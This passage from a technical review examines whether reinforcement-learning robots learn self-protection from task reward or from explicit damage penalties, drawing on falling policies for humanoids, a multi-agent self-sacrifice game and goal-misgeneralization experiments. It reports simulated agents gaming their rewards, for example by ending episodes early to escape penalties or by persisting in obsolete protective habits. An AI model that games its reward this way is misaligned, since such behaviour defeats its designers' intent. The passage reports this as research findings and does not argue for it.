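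GR00T did not learn by reinforcement learning on a task reward, and Balaji and colleagues used it without further training. The wiping policy learned by imitating people, who couldn't see the health score in about half of their demonstrations. The results therefore show that a robot can have a high success rate while taking damage, but they don't show whether a robot rewarded only for wiping would learn to press more gently. In this simulator, that reward would do little to discourage pressing too hard, because it doesn't slow the robot down.

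### Hazards with and without an ending

A navigation task allows a closer comparison between harm that lowers reward and harm that does not. In *ROSARL*, Nangue Tasse, Love and colleagues (2023) used a simple simulated robot that drives across a flat area to a goal. Each time the robot reaches the goal, the goal moves to a random new place. The robot earns reward for approaching and reaching each goal, and it can sense the distance to hazards in its way.

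In the original version of the task, every episode lasts 1,000 steps, and the robot can drive through a hazard and carry on. The simulator records a cost, but a learner that considers only reward ignores it. In the harder version, touching a hazard brings a small penalty of one point and ends the episode, so the robot also loses the reward it could have earned afterward.

Nangue Tasse and colleagues trained robots on both versions with TRPO, a standard algorithm that improves a policy in small steps. In the original version, TRPO entered hazards more often than the safer method they had developed did, which is unsurprising because hazards did not reduce its reward.

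TRPO still hit hazards often in the harder version. Its episodes were short, and Nangue Tasse and colleagues conclude that it had learned to collect reward quickly along routes that were likely to end in a collision. Their safer method collided far less but also earned less reward. This suggests that TRPO kept colliding because the risky routes earned more, not because it had failed to detect the collisions. A more skilled robot might still have earned more by staying intact.

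The one-point deduction may have made little difference. On the delivery robot's two routes past the stairs, the highest risk worth taking was 1.99% when a break cost it only future deliveries. If a break also cost one point, the limit would be

(1 − γ²) × W/(W + 1),

where W is the value of the parcel and all later work. With γ = 0.99 and W = 8.8, the limit falls only to 1.8%.

In the harder version, hitting a hazard both ends the episode and deducts a point, so comparing the two versions cannot separate these effects. Collision counts are also hard to compare, because a robot can hit only one hazard per episode in the harder version but many in the original. In both versions, the harm is defined only by the task's rules, and the hazards have no physical effect on the robot's body.

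### The Minmax penalty

Ending the episode and deducting a point did not prevent collisions, so Nangue Tasse and colleagues asked how large a penalty would be needed. They assume that every episode eventually ends and that the robot's return is the undiscounted sum of its rewards. They define the Minmax penalty as a threshold on the reward for entering an unsafe final state. When the reward is below this threshold, the best policy always minimises the probability of reaching such a state, whatever the task reward.

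If task rewards lie between R_min and R_max, the Minmax penalty is whichever is lower of R_min and

(R_min − R_max) × D/C.

D, the *diameter*, is the longest average time to finish an episode under any policy that eventually finishes. A longer episode gives the robot more opportunity to earn reward by taking risks, so the penalty has to be larger. C, the *controllability*, measures how much the choice of policy affects the chance of ending safely. It is 1 if each action's outcome is certain and approaches 0 if outcomes are mostly luck. With rewards between 0 and 1, a diameter of 50 steps and a controllability of 1, the penalty is −50. If controllability is 0.5, the penalty is −100.

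When the robot has less control over whether it breaks, a safer policy reduces the risk less, so the penalty for breaking must be larger to make caution worthwhile. If caution lowers task reward by 5 points and the chance of breaking by 10 percentage points, the penalty must exceed 50 points before caution increases the robot's expected total reward.

A smaller penalty may be enough for a particular task, because the guarantee covers every possible task reward within the range. Nangue Tasse and colleagues claim that any smaller penalty makes the best policy unsafe, but their own four-state example seems to contradict this. When outcomes were close to random, a penalty that ignored the diameter was smaller than the Minmax penalty but still produced safe policies.

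Neither D nor C is easy to measure, so the practical algorithm calculates the penalty from the robot's value estimates. It records the lowest and highest values estimated so far for any state, V_min and V_max. When the robot enters an unsafe state, it receives V_min − V_max or the lowest reward seen so far, whichever is lower.

Unlike termination alone, the Minmax penalty still deters a robot that has little reward left to earn. Suppose the best situation is worth 100 points, the worst 0 and the robot's current situation 20. If the episode ends, the robot loses those 20 points, and the Minmax penalty subtracts another 100. The penalty also grows as the robot becomes more skilled, because V_max rises.

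In the harder navigation task, the penalty greatly reduced collisions, while two established methods that tried to keep the recorded cost at zero still collided often. The theory no longer applies in the original task, where hazards don't end the episode, so Nangue Tasse and colleagues deducted the penalty on every step the robot spent in a hazard. The robot entered hazards less than with the other methods, but it had difficulty both avoiding them and reaching its goals.

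Another test of the method used a grid world where the robot starts next to lava and sometimes moves in a random direction. As these random moves became more common, the algorithm learned a larger penalty, but the robot still fell into the lava more often because a penalty can't prevent accidents that the robot doesn't control.

### Hazards that chase the robot

In *GUARD*, Zhao, Sun and colleagues (2023) tested unpenalised robots with more varied bodies, including a drone, robot arms and a four-legged walker. They distinguish hazards that block a robot, which it has to go around to reach its goal, from hazards it can pass through, which affect only the recorded cost. They again used TRPO as the baseline that maximises reward and ignores cost.

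In one test, Zhao and colleagues replaced eight stationary hazards with eight "ghosts" that drift towards the robot, and kept the same rule for counting costs. TRPO's cost rose for every robot body they compared, so the robots had not learned to avoid the ghosts well enough to offset being chased.

That alone doesn't show that the robots were indifferent, since a moving hazard is also harder to avoid. But algorithms that took cost into account generally incurred less of it than TRPO, so the robots could often have avoided more hazards than they did when only the task counted. However, methods that weighed cost against reward often earned much less reward with the more complex bodies.

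### Jumping instead of taking the stairs

In *HASARD* (2025), Tomilin, Fang and Pechenizkiy measured how much health a learner will give up when losing it carries no penalty. They built six tasks with the engine of the shooting game *Doom*. The learner controls a game character, not a robot, and the physics is simple, but the character can injure itself. The learner sees only what a player would see on the screen.

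One task starts the character at the top of a cave with a winding staircase. The character earns 0.05 points for each unit of depth. It can drop up to 96 units without harm, but loses 0.1 points of health for each unit beyond that. In another task, the character collects items scattered among pools of lava. It starts with 1,000 points of health and loses one for each step in the lava.

Tomilin and colleagues trained PPO, a standard algorithm, on reward alone. They compared it with PPOPID, a version that continually adjusts a penalty to keep damage within a set limit. These are the results at the easiest level, averaged over five training runs.

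| Task | Method | Reward | Health lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cave | PPO | 243.4 | 475.6 |
| Cave | PPOPID | 231.5 | 43.9 |
| Lava | PPO | 51.6 | 172.9 |
| Lava | PPOPID | 45.2 | 50.5 |

In the cave, PPO learned to leap straight to the bottom. PPOPID followed the staircase, lost 91% less health and earned only 5% less reward. Health did not count towards PPO's reward, so this small difference was enough to make it jump. Discounting also favours the leap because the stairs take longer to reach the same depth. At the bottom, the character has no depth left to gain, so even a crippling landing would not reduce its future reward.

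In the lava task, a character that ran out of health could collect no more items, so an injury could in principle reduce reward. But the PPO agent lost only about 17% of its health in an average episode, so it could wade through lava for a few more items without coming close to running out. A robot may likewise learn to tolerate any wear that leaves it working until the end of the episode.

### The same harm with a higher price

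Tomilin and colleagues also made a stricter version of each task, in which breaking a safety rule has immediate consequences. Two of these versions show what PPO does when the same harm reduces reward more.

In the first task, the character collects weapons and delivers them to a starting zone, earning more for heavier ones. Carrying too much slows the character down in the standard version and makes it drop everything in the strict version. PPO often overloaded the character in the standard version, but in the strict version it learned to leave the heavier weapons behind without receiving any cost signal. On average, it exceeded the carrying limit about once in 14 episodes of the strict version and earned a reward of 14.0, compared with 9.7 in the standard version.

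PPO learned to avoid overloading, which injures nobody, but not a fall that removed hundreds of points of health. Its behavior depended on the effect on reward, not the severity of the harm. The weapons task suggests that timing matters too. Losing the whole load reduces reward immediately, whereas moving slowly reduces it gradually by leaving less time for deliveries, and that loss is harder to trace to one heavy weapon.

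The cave is an exception to the pattern. In the strict version, any fall that causes damage ends the episode, but PPO still jumped and earned only the 38.4 points from its first leap. PPOLag, another method with an adjustable penalty, learned to reach the bottom without a damaging fall and earned 194.4 points, about five times as many.

Discounting may explain part of this. Each stair is 24 units lower than the last and earns 1.2 points. With the discount factor of 0.99 that Tomilin and colleagues used, a character that needs four decisions per stair has a return of about 30 points, while an immediate leap returns up to 38. A skilled character could drop four stairs at a time without injury, and if each drop took four decisions, its return would be about 100. But a beginner that discovers the leap first would have to give it up and accept a lower return while it practised the stairs.

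Subtracting the recorded cost from PPO's reward at a fixed rate did not stop the character from jumping. So a learner may never find a policy that avoids damage, even when the penalty is large enough to make that policy the best one. In other strict tasks, the penalised learners instead became so cautious that they earned almost no reward.

### When self-destruction pays

In all these tasks, damage was at most a side effect of a shortcut. But some rewards make a robot's destruction worthwhile, as can happen when several robots share a reward and one can help the others by sacrificing itself.

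*On the Use and Misuse of Absorbing States in Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning* (Cohen, Teng and colleagues, 2021) studies this question in a simulated game called Dungeon Escape. Five characters share one point if at least one of them leaves through a locked door. A green dragon has the key. To get it, a character must run into the dragon, which removes both from the game and lets another character pick up the key. This must happen before the green dragon reaches a portal, and the group must keep the character with the key away from two other dragons.

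The character that sacrifices itself is gone by the time the others escape, so an algorithm that learns from each character's own experience has no reward to associate with the sacrifice. Cohen and colleagues use the term *posthumous credit assignment* for the problem of crediting an action with a reward that arrives after the character that took it is gone.

A small example shows how this reverses the lesson. Suppose the group has a 50% chance of escaping while the green dragon is alive and a 90% chance once it is dead, and ignore discounting within those estimates. With γ = 0.99, the correction to the estimated value after a sacrifice is

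from the character's own experience: 0 + 0.99 × 0 − 0.5 = −0.5

from the group's experience: 0 + 0.99 × 0.9 − 0.5 = +0.39.

The first calculation discourages the sacrifice and the second encourages it, although the character disappears in both.

Cohen and colleagues compared three algorithms, with ten training runs each. PPO trained each character on its own experience. COMA, an existing method, used a shared value estimate for the whole group and replaced missing characters' observations with zeros. MA-POCA, their new method, also used a shared estimate but based it only on the characters still in the game. COMA and MA-POCA also estimated each character's contribution by comparing the group's result with the result expected if only that character had acted differently.

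Characters trained with PPO learned to use the key when they saw it, but did not learn that one of them had to run into the green dragon to get it. They escaped roughly half the time, when one of them hit the dragon by accident. Their reward fell as training continued, which Cohen and colleagues take as a sign that they were learning to avoid the dragon. Characters trained with MA-POCA learned to make the sacrifice, and those trained with COMA eventually did too, but much more slowly.

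PPO's characters may have avoided the dragon partly because a character that stays in the game can still share the point if another sacrifices itself to obtain the key. PPO also did worse than the other two methods in two tasks where no character ever disappeared, so learning from individual experience has other disadvantages. But those disadvantages alone would not explain why PPO learned to avoid this dragon.

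The PPO characters appear to protect themselves and the MA-POCA characters do not, although both groups played the same game for the same shared reward. They differ because MA-POCA, unlike PPO, counts reward that arrives after a character has left the game.

A fleet of delivery robots could face a similar choice. Suppose five robots each earn one point per step, and one of them could wedge a broken lift door open until its battery died. If this let the other four deliver 30% more, the fleet would gain 1.2 points per step and lose 1. With γ = 0.99, the net gain is 20 points if the door stays open indefinitely. A learner that maximised the fleet's return would wedge the door open, but one that counted only the robot's own parcels would not, because it would lose 100 points.

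## What does an explicit damage signal teach that task reward does not?

An explicit damage signal can teach a robot to reduce the damage from an accident it can no longer avoid. Suppose the delivery robot has already tipped over the edge of the stairs. If the fall will end its work however it lands, it will earn no more reward, so task reward gives it no reason to land on its steel base rather than its camera. CaT doesn't give it a reason either, because CaT can only cut future reward. A signal that deducts more points for a smashed camera than for a scratched base gives the robot a reason to land on its base.

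Robots also get no practice at landing, because training episodes usually end when the robot falls. Ending the episode there can help a robot learn to walk, but it cuts out everything that happens after the fall. Ju, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Continue, Abort, or Fall*, describe the same problem in humanoids that learn flips by copying recorded human movements. Each episode ends as soon as the robot strays from the recording, so the policy is never trained on what happens after a flip goes wrong. *Robot Crash Course* (2025) notes that most work on simulated characters tries to prevent falls, for example by ending the episode early or penalising falls.

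Ju and colleagues trained two backup policies for front flips by a simulated Unitree G1, a commercial humanoid robot. One aborts the flip and tries to land the robot on its feet. The other lets the robot fall and is penalized for impacts to the head and hands and for overloaded joints. The researchers started training both policies from moments when a disturbance had upset the flip. The table shows how often the robot's head and hands hit something when the researchers quadrupled the random disturbances.

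| Policy | Head contact | Hand contact |
|---|---|---|
| Original flip | 62% | 82% |
| Abort and land on feet | 17% | 26% |
| Protective fall | 4% | 22% |

The abort policy had no penalty for hitting its head or hands on the ground, so much of the improvement seems to come from practice with failed flips and a reward for landing upright. The protective policy hit its head even less often, but the penalty was only one incentive to avoid head contact, which also ended the episode and cut off a survival bonus.

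Task reward could in principle teach a robot to land softly, but the simulator would have to model which landings break which parts and let a robot that lands softly get up and resume its task. A soft landing would then preserve future reward. A damage penalty teaches soft landings directly, without such a simulator.

### Teaching a humanoid how to land

*SafeFall* (Meng, Liu and colleagues, 2025) gives a G1 robot a policy used only for falling. While the robot walks, a separate network monitors its tilt and joint movements and switches to the falling policy when a fall looks unavoidable.

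To train this network, the researchers simulated 81,920 walks disturbed by pushes, slips, trips, delays and sensor errors. They labelled the first two thirds of each walk as safe and the last moments before impact as falling, and ignored the uncertain period between. According to their results table, when the "falling" label covered the last 0.2 seconds, the network gave 0.41 seconds of warning on average and raised a false alarm in 0.06% of stable moments. (The text lists the 0.41-second warning under a 0.1-second label, for which the table gives 0.29 seconds.) Extending the label to 0.4 seconds increased the warning to 0.70 seconds but raised the false-alarm rate to 0.16%.

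A false alarm makes the robot fall unnecessarily. The network produces 50 outputs a second, so a false-alarm rate of 0.06% would mean one about every 33 seconds if they didn't come in clusters. Meng and colleagues saw no false alarms when they gently pushed the real robot.

The falling policy learned from a reward that contains no task at all. For each body part that touches the ground, the software calculates

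cost = w × max(F − mg, 0),

where F is the contact force, mg is the part's weight and w is its importance. The value of w is 1,000 for the head and hands, 1 for parts such as the shins and shoulders, and 0.5 for parts such as the torso, thighs and elbows. The robot loses points for the average cost of the parts in contact, plus 0.3 times the largest cost. It also loses points for overloading its joints and for abrupt movements.

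Under this formula, 1 newton of excess force on a hand incurs the same penalty as 2,000 newtons on the torso. Meng and colleagues based the weights on how much the robot needs each part and how expensive it is to replace, whereas task reward alone doesn't include repair costs.

Every term in the reward is a deduction, but the robot can't gain by ending an episode early because every episode lasts 40 steps, or 0.8 seconds. The simulator supplies force readings during training to calculate the reward. The finished policy doesn't receive them, so the real robot doesn't need a damage sensor.

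Meng and colleagues compared the policy with simpler responses in more than 5,000 simulated falls. In damping mode, a common emergency setting, the motors only resist movement.

| Response to the fall | Peak joint torque (N·m) | Peak contact force (N) | Contact with protected parts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep trying to walk | 613 | 4,036 | 99% |
| Hold a standing pose | 402 | 3,132 | 82% |
| Damping mode | 304 | 3,138 | 56% |
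| Falling policy, first training stage only | 295 | 2,768 | 43% |
| Falling policy, both stages | 132 | 1,279 | 0.7% |

The paper's headline reductions, 78.4% in torque and 68.3% in contact force, are for the finished policy compared with a robot that keeps trying to walk. The policy reduces torque by 57% and contact force by 59% compared with damping mode.

The damage reward had little effect until the robot trained on realistic falls. In the first stage of training, the robot started from random poses just above the ground, and its results were only slightly better than in damping mode. In the second stage, it started from falls that had occurred in the disturbed walks. That stage also used more detailed collision shapes, so the realistic falls may not explain all of the improvement.

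The large reductions in force and torque come only from simulation, and the evidence from hardware is more modest. The researchers pushed a real G1, made it step off a 30 cm platform and tripped it while it ran at 3 metres per second. It braced with its elbows and turned its hands away from the ground. Motion capture gave a peak impulse of 286.1 newton-seconds, 22.1% lower than in damping mode.

Training took about 280 GPU hours, which Meng and colleagues attribute to the short impacts, because most of a fall provides almost no information about damage. *Soft Responsive Materials Enhance Humanoid Safety* (2026) reports that ordinary reinforcement learning often failed to find a stable way of falling, while imitation learning succeeded. SafeFall is reliable only on flat or nearly flat ground, so it would not cover a fall down the stairs. *Unified Perceptive Fall Safety for Humanoids* (2026)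 addresses uneven terrain by adding a depth camera and training on human demonstrations combined with many simulated surfaces.

### The same robot with different priorities

A month after SafeFall, Shi, Lyu and Wang (2025), in *Discovering Self-Protective Falling Policy for Humanoid Robot via Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained the same model of robot to fall and made different choices about what to protect. Their reward has nine terms, all of them penalties:

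- speed of the robot's body
- contact forces on the head, torso and pelvis
- contact forces on all parts, with less weight on the ankles
- joints moving fast into their end stops
- joints beyond their position limits
- motor torque near or above its limit
- large torque in general
- abrupt changes in commands
- abrupt changes in joint speed

Shi and colleagues' robot learned to spread its legs and brace itself with bent arms, which formed a triangle with the ground. Its head, torso and pelvis took less contact force than those of a robot that held its starting pose, and its wrists took more. SafeFall's robot instead spared its hands and landed on its torso in sideways falls. A damage signal teaches a robot to protect the parts its trainers consider important, and the difference between the two robots fits how their rewards treated the torso. Meng and colleagues treated it as a sturdy shell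 in SafeFall, while Shi and colleagues treated it as a critical part.

Shi and colleagues tested the policy in 162 simulated situations, including pushes of up to 750 newtons and the failure of a leg motor. It had the lowest contact force and motion energy of the four methods they compared, but holding the starting pose caused less impact at the joints' end stops. These measures closely match the penalties the policy was trained to minimise, so the results show that the training worked, but they don't show that a real robot would need fewer repairs.

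The team also ran the policy on a real G1. A researcher pushed the robot while it walked on the spot, and the team switched to the falling policy at the same moment. The images show the robot bracing itself as it did in simulation, but they don't measure the force of the impact. Because the team switched policies at the moment of the push, the robot didn't have to detect the fall in time.

Shi and colleagues first tried rewarding the robot directly for bracing with its arms. The simulated robot earned this reward by pushing its arms straight against the ground, which they judged likely to break the joints on a real machine. They report similar problems with most of the other rewards they tried. When they penalised forces instead of prescribing a posture, the robot found the bent-arm brace, though they still had to choose the right forces to penalise.

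### When a penalty stops the robot from trying

A penalty for impacts may teach a robot that handles objects to avoid touching them, an option that a falling robot doesn't have with the ground. Huang, Zambelli and colleagues (2019) found this in *Learning Gentle Object Manipulation with Curiosity-Driven Deep Reinforcement Learning*, when they trained a five-fingered Shadow hand to press a block. The hand's tendons make it prone to wear.

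The hand earned 1 point for pressing with more than 5 newtons. Huang and colleagues defined an impact m as the increase in force from one step to the next, at 20 steps per second, and subtracted

m/(1 + e^(−2(m − 2)))

points for each impact. A jump straight to 5 newtons costs almost 5 points, so the hand loses 4 points overall. If it builds up the force in five steps of 1 newton, the impacts cost only 0.6 points and it gains 0.4. Pressing gently is therefore the best policy, but a beginner tends to hit the block hard before it discovers this. Until then, the best result it knows is the 0 points it gets for touching nothing.

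In simulation, Huang and colleagues trained the hand five times with each reward. The hand learned quickly with task reward alone but hit the block hard. When they added the impact penalty, it learned to avoid all contact.

Making the hand curious about the penalty solved this. A set of networks predicted the penalty for each action, and the hand earned a bonus when the prediction was poor. The bonus offset most of the penalty for small impacts and almost none of it for large ones, which encouraged light touches. The hand then learned as fast as it had without a penalty, and with smaller impacts. A more general curiosity about how its body and surroundings would move did not work, because the hand explored unusual finger positions instead of touching the block.

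In a harder version, any impact above 3 newtons counted as breaking the block, which ended the episode and deducted half a point, while success earned 5 points. The hand had to build up its force over at least two steps. With only these rewards, it broke the block a few times and then stopped touching it. Adding the impact penalty helped, and adding curiosity about the penalty helped more. The likely reason is that the impact penalty was smaller for lighter contacts, whereas the half-point deduction was the same for every break.

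The researchers repeated both tasks on a real Shadow hand, with three training runs for each method. The hand trained with curiosity about the penalty again learned fastest and most consistently. Pressing a block is a simple task, though, and they measured impacts rather than tendon wear.

### Sensing strain without losing points for it

A trainer can avoid some of these side effects by giving the robot a damage signal as a sensor input without changing the reward. Navarro-Guerrero and colleagues compared using the signal as an input with using it in the reward. In their simulated NAO arm, the signal rose as a joint neared its limit, giving advance warning of harm.

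Deducting points slowed learning by 44% compared with task reward alone, while the extra inputs did not significantly affect learning speed. Using both slowed learning by 19%. The arm with the extra inputs ended up 31% more accurate than the arm with task reward alone, but the difference was not statistically significant.

In a follow-up, *The effects on adaptive behaviour of negatively valenced signals in reinforcement learning*, Navarro-Guerrero, Lowe and Wermter tried four ways of increasing the signal near a joint's limit. The table shows the measured potential for damage. For the arm with task reward alone, it was 95.4 during learning and 3.9 afterwards.

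| How the signal increases | Penalty, during learning | Input, during learning | Penalty, after learning | Input, after learning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Only at the limit itself | 90.5 | 96.5 | 3.2 | 4.1 |
| In a straight line | 119.1 | 102.9 | 4.2 | 4.3 |
| In a steep curve | 143.0 | 92.4 | 4.9 | 3.1 |
| In a shallow curve | 135.9 | 88.1 | 1.7 | 3.6 |

Three of the four penalties increased the total strain during learning, probably because the arm took longer to learn its task. The penalty with the shallow curve produced the lowest strain of all after learning, but 42% more than task reward alone during learning. Anyone training a real robot would have to count the strain from both periods. Navarro-Guerrero and colleagues report that none of the results after learning differed significantly from those with task reward alone, so the shallow curve's low strain after learning may be partly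 due to chance.

The researchers attribute the slower learning to information lost when reward and punishment are combined into one number. A total of 0 can mean that nothing happened or that a reward and a penalty cancelled out. The experiment supports using inputs, but it doesn't show that this loss caused the slower learning. The joint angles already contained the same information, and the arm with both inputs and penalties learned faster than the arm with penalties alone, even though both arms had reward and punishment combined in the same way.

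The learning algorithm could also explain why penalties slowed learning. It changed the policy only after an action turned out better than expected. A penalty could lower the estimated value of a situation, but it never pushed the policy directly away from a harmful action. Penalties might slow learning less with algorithms that do push the policy away from such actions.

### Separate policies for working and for staying safe

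Ju and colleagues tested whether one policy could both perform the flip and fall safely. They subtracted the same damage terms from the flip's reward and let failed attempts continue to the ground. Their system of separate policies used networks to predict which policy could still avoid a fall. It completed more flips and had less head impact than the combined policy, and it also did better than single policies trained to copy its decisions. The comparison favours separating the flip from safe falling, although the combined policy could include only one of the two backup goals.

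Yu, Liu and Turk (2020), in *Protective Policy Transfer*, trained a task policy for walking or running and a protective policy for staying in a safe posture, to reduce falls when a robot moves to a new environment. The protective policy's reward was mainly a survival bonus, so it measured safety but not the severity of damage. A network estimated how safe the robot would be if it took one more step with the task policy and then switched to the protective one.

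In the new environment, the robot starts with only the protective policy, then gradually gives the task policy more control until it falls for the first time. A second round adjusts how soon the robot returns to the task after the protective policy takes over, and ends at the second fall. The method therefore allows at most two falls in the new environment, though the robot has already fallen many times in the original simulation.

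Yu and colleagues tested this on simulated robots whose new environment had different physics and delayed signals. The task policy alone stayed safe for 15% to 30% of the maximum time, depending on the robot, compared with 75% to 100% for the protective policy. A search that allowed more falls, seven to ten on average, found combinations that earned 10% to 26% more task reward, so limiting falls reduced performance.

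A single policy trained with a survival bonus four times as large earned less task reward than the two-policy method on all four robots. However, the single policy could not adjust to the new environment, so the gap isn't due to separating the policies alone. *Pain and self-preservation in autonomous robots* offers some further support from a simulated predator-avoidance task, where combining innate reactions, habits and planning had clear advantages over simpler systems in some situations.

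### Learning about fatal places from examples

A robot on its own can't learn from an accident that destroys it. In *Avoiding Death through Fear Intrinsic Conditioning*, Sanchez, Sahin and colleagues (2025) tried to teach danger from examples instead. For the delivery robot, these might be short clips of the view as it approaches the stairs.

The learner moved through Sidewalk, a simulated scene it saw only through a camera. Entering a dangerous area ended the episode without a penalty. The researchers recorded 38 three-step sequences that approached the danger and 38 that did not. A memory network compared the learner's latest views with these examples and deducted points when the match to danger exceeded a threshold. With a low threshold, the learner was penalized for views that loosely resembled the danger examples, and with a high one, only for close matches.

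| Basis for the deduction | Average episode length (limit 150 steps) | Average task reward |
|---|---|---|
| None | 115.1 | 0 |
| Single images | 60.8 | 0.000 |
| Sequences, threshold 0.25 | 128.7 | 0.001 |
| Sequences, threshold 0.60 | 135.4 | 0.000 |
| Sequences, threshold 0.95 | 108.0 | 0.001 |

With the two lower thresholds, the learner survived 12% and 18% longer than without the fear signal. But it almost never reached its goal, whereas a method that started from a known good policy earned 0.769. On average, its episodes also ended well before the 150-step limit, so although the examples reduced its need to experience the danger, it must still have entered the dangerous area often.

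The older method, which recognised danger from single images, made survival worse. It deducted some reward at every step, about half a point on average, so the learner did best by ending the episode quickly. The signal was meant to represent fear of death, but it gave the learner an incentive to die, just as negative rewards gave the pendulum an incentive to tip over.

### Instrumental self-protection and explicit penalties compared

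The table draws on these experiments and the earlier ones. Cells marked "Argument" are based on reasoning without a direct test, and the others are based on at least one experiment, usually in simulation.

| Point of comparison | Instrumental self-protection | Explicit damage penalty |
|---|---|---|
| What harm is covered | Only harm that lowers task reward. A robot arm dropped a plate, and a game character jumped into injurious falls, when neither cost reward. | Any harm the trainer measures, weighted as the trainer chooses. Two teams taught the same model of humanoid to protect different parts. |
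| Gradual wear | Weak, because discounting shrinks the cost of a distant breakdown. (Argument) | Can charge for each strain as it happens. The tests measured impacts and strain, not the resulting wear. (Argument) |
| Behaviour after failure is certain | No reason to limit the damage if no task reward remains. (Argument) | The robot can learn a softer landing. Simulated contact forces were 59% lower than in damping mode. |
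| Damaging trials needed | Usually some breakdowns, since only a breakdown reveals its cost. (Argument) | Strain short of a breakdown also carries information, but three of four penalties on the NAO arm increased total strain during learning. |
| Effect on exploration | Can discourage difficult attempts. Humanoids stopped at stepping stones, although a reward for upright posture contributed. | Can discourage all contact. Curiosity about the penalty restored it in the Shadow hand. |
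| Ways the signal is gamed | If future rewards are negative, the learner may end the episode early, as the pendulum did. | The learner may avoid the task, or end the episode to escape a constant penalty, as in Sidewalk. |

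## Does learned self-protection continue once it stops helping the task?

Damage reduces a robot's reward throughout training, whether through lost task reward or a penalty. The robot can therefore learn either to avoid damage only when it would reduce reward or to avoid it regardless. These two policies look the same until damage stops reducing reward.

Suppose the delivery robot's owner fits a railing across the top of the stairs, so the short route is now safe. A robot whose caution depends on the risk would start taking the short route, while one that avoids stairs out of habit would still take the long way round. This is a fair test only if the railing is visible to the robot's camera. A finished policy gives the same commands for the same sensor readings, so a robot that cannot detect the railing would behave as it did before.

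A persistent detour could be a case of *goal misgeneralization*, in which a trained agent in a new situation competently pursues a goal that matched the intended one only during training. Shah, Varma and colleagues (2022) define the term in *Goal Misgeneralization* as requiring that the agent be capable of achieving the intended goal there and that its behaviour fit some other goal instead. A robot that stalls in front of the railing fails in a different way, because it no longer does anything competently. The definition doesn't require the agent to represent a goal internally or to desire anything.

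### Collecting shields after the monsters are gone

Shah and colleagues tested a protective behaviour this way in a simulated world of 14 by 14 squares. Each episode started with an agent, five monsters, five shields and five apples. The agent earned 1 point for each apple and lost 1 point whenever a monster caught it without a shield. If it was carrying a shield, the collision destroyed both the monster and the shield. The agent could not reliably escape by running away, because each monster had a 20% chance of moving twice in a turn.

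Shields earned no points themselves, so they were worth collecting only while monsters remained. The best policy was to collect mainly shields at first, then switch to apples once the monsters were gone.

The researchers trained agents on episodes of 25, 100 or 200 steps, then tested them all on episodes of 200 steps. Monsters were almost always present in the first 25 steps, so an agent trained only on 25-step episodes could do well by always preferring shields. In the 200-step test, agents had often destroyed every monster after about 25 steps, leaving shields useless for up to 175 steps.

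The agents trained on 25 steps kept collecting shields, and over the test they picked up more shields and fewer apples than the agents trained on 200 steps. They adjusted somewhat, and Shah and colleagues place them between an agent that always prefers shields and one that wants them only when monsters are around. The agents trained on 100 steps behaved almost identically to those trained on 200. Once the monsters were gone, both groups picked up shields about as often as an agent moving at random, which suggests they did so only by accident.

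The agents could see the whole grid, so they had the information that no monsters remained, but the 25-step agents lacked practice in a world without monsters. The extra shields are better evidence of a persistent habit than the lower apple count, because an agent might also collect fewer apples if it is less skilled at finding them. For each result, the researchers did ten training runs, discarded the best and worst, and averaged the other eight.

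However, the agents lost a point for each contact, which is an explicit damage penalty, so they did not learn this protection from task reward alone. Contact did not otherwise stop them from collecting apples. The experiment shows that protective behaviour can outlast a threat in a simulated agent, but not whether the same happens in a physical robot that avoids damage only because a breakdown would interrupt its work.

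A second experiment used only task reward but involved no danger. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) trained an agent in a maze of keys and chests. It was rewarded only for opening chests, and each chest used up one key. Training mazes had twice as many chests as keys, so every key was valuable. Test mazes reversed this ratio, so half the keys were useless. The agent still routinely collected all the keys before opening the remaining chests, although this delayed its reward.

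Keys were only a means to open chests, just as staying intact is only a means to deliver parcels. The experiment therefore shows that an agent can keep pursuing a means after it stops helping, even if the trainer never rewarded the means directly. It is plausible that the same happens with avoiding damage, but the experiment did not test this.

### The agent that stayed away from the coin

The platform game CoinRun comes closer to combining pure task reward with danger. The character starts at the left of each level and is rewarded only for reaching a coin. Touching a monster or lava ends the level. The character thus learns to avoid monsters because of this rule, without any penalty for touching them or bonus for surviving.

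In training, the coin was always at the far right. When Langosco and colleagues moved it to random places, the agent generally ignored it and went to the end of the level. In their 2023 paper *CoinRun*, Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues repeated the experiment with 50,000 test levels. Their trained agent got the coin in 59.1% of them, compared with 55.5% for a simple program that moved right at random heights. They suggest that the agent's small advantage came from avoiding obstacles, not from looking for the coin.

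In one level that Armstrong and colleagues illustrate, the agent stayed on the left, away from the monsters, although it could have won by going towards them. They describe it as "too afraid to go near the monsters", and apologise for the anthropomorphism in a footnote. An agent trained with their own proprietary method jumped straight to the coin before the monsters came near. After that, the monsters no longer mattered because the agent had no more reward to lose.

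According to the paper's caption, the agent may have learned to go right, and stayed back because it was looking for a way around the monsters. Avoiding them would then still have served its learned goal, since a collision would have stopped it from going right. So although this looks like caution that has outlived its use, it would have been reasonable given the agent's mistake about the coin.

A single level cannot distinguish between the two explanations. A better test would put the coin back at the far right, beside monsters that could reach the agent only after it had taken the coin. Going right and getting the coin would then both require approaching the monsters, so an agent that still held back would be doing so out of habit.

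The Khepera made a comparable mistake when it followed the relocated lamps instead of returning to its charger.

### Why training can leave a useless habit in place

Training removes a useless habit only if the habit reduces reward during training. In *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025) work out when that reduction is too small for training to remove the habit. They call the unintended goal a *proxy goal*, and they call a training situation *distinguishing* if an agent can pursue the proxy goal there by doing worse on the true goal.

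Their proof scales returns to lie between 0 and 1. Suppose a share α of the training situations is distinguishing, and training stops once the policy's average return is within ε of the best possible. A policy that always pursues the proxy loses at most 1 in each distinguishing situation and nothing elsewhere, so it loses at most α on average. If α is no larger than ε, training can stop at this policy. The proof shows that the habit can survive, but it doesn't give the probability of this happening.

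The delivery robot can lose very little reward in training by always taking the long route. Suppose that 1% of the buildings in training have a railing at the stairs, and that the short route is too dangerous in the rest. With a discount factor γ of 0.99, a robot that works indefinitely in a building with a railing has a return of 9.55 points on the 10-step route and 7.88 on the 12-step route. Always taking the long route therefore loses 1.67 points in 1% of buildings, or 0.017 points on average. That is about 0.2% of the robot's return, and chance differences between training runs could easily hide it. If every building gets a railing after training, the same habit reduces the robot's return by 17.5%.

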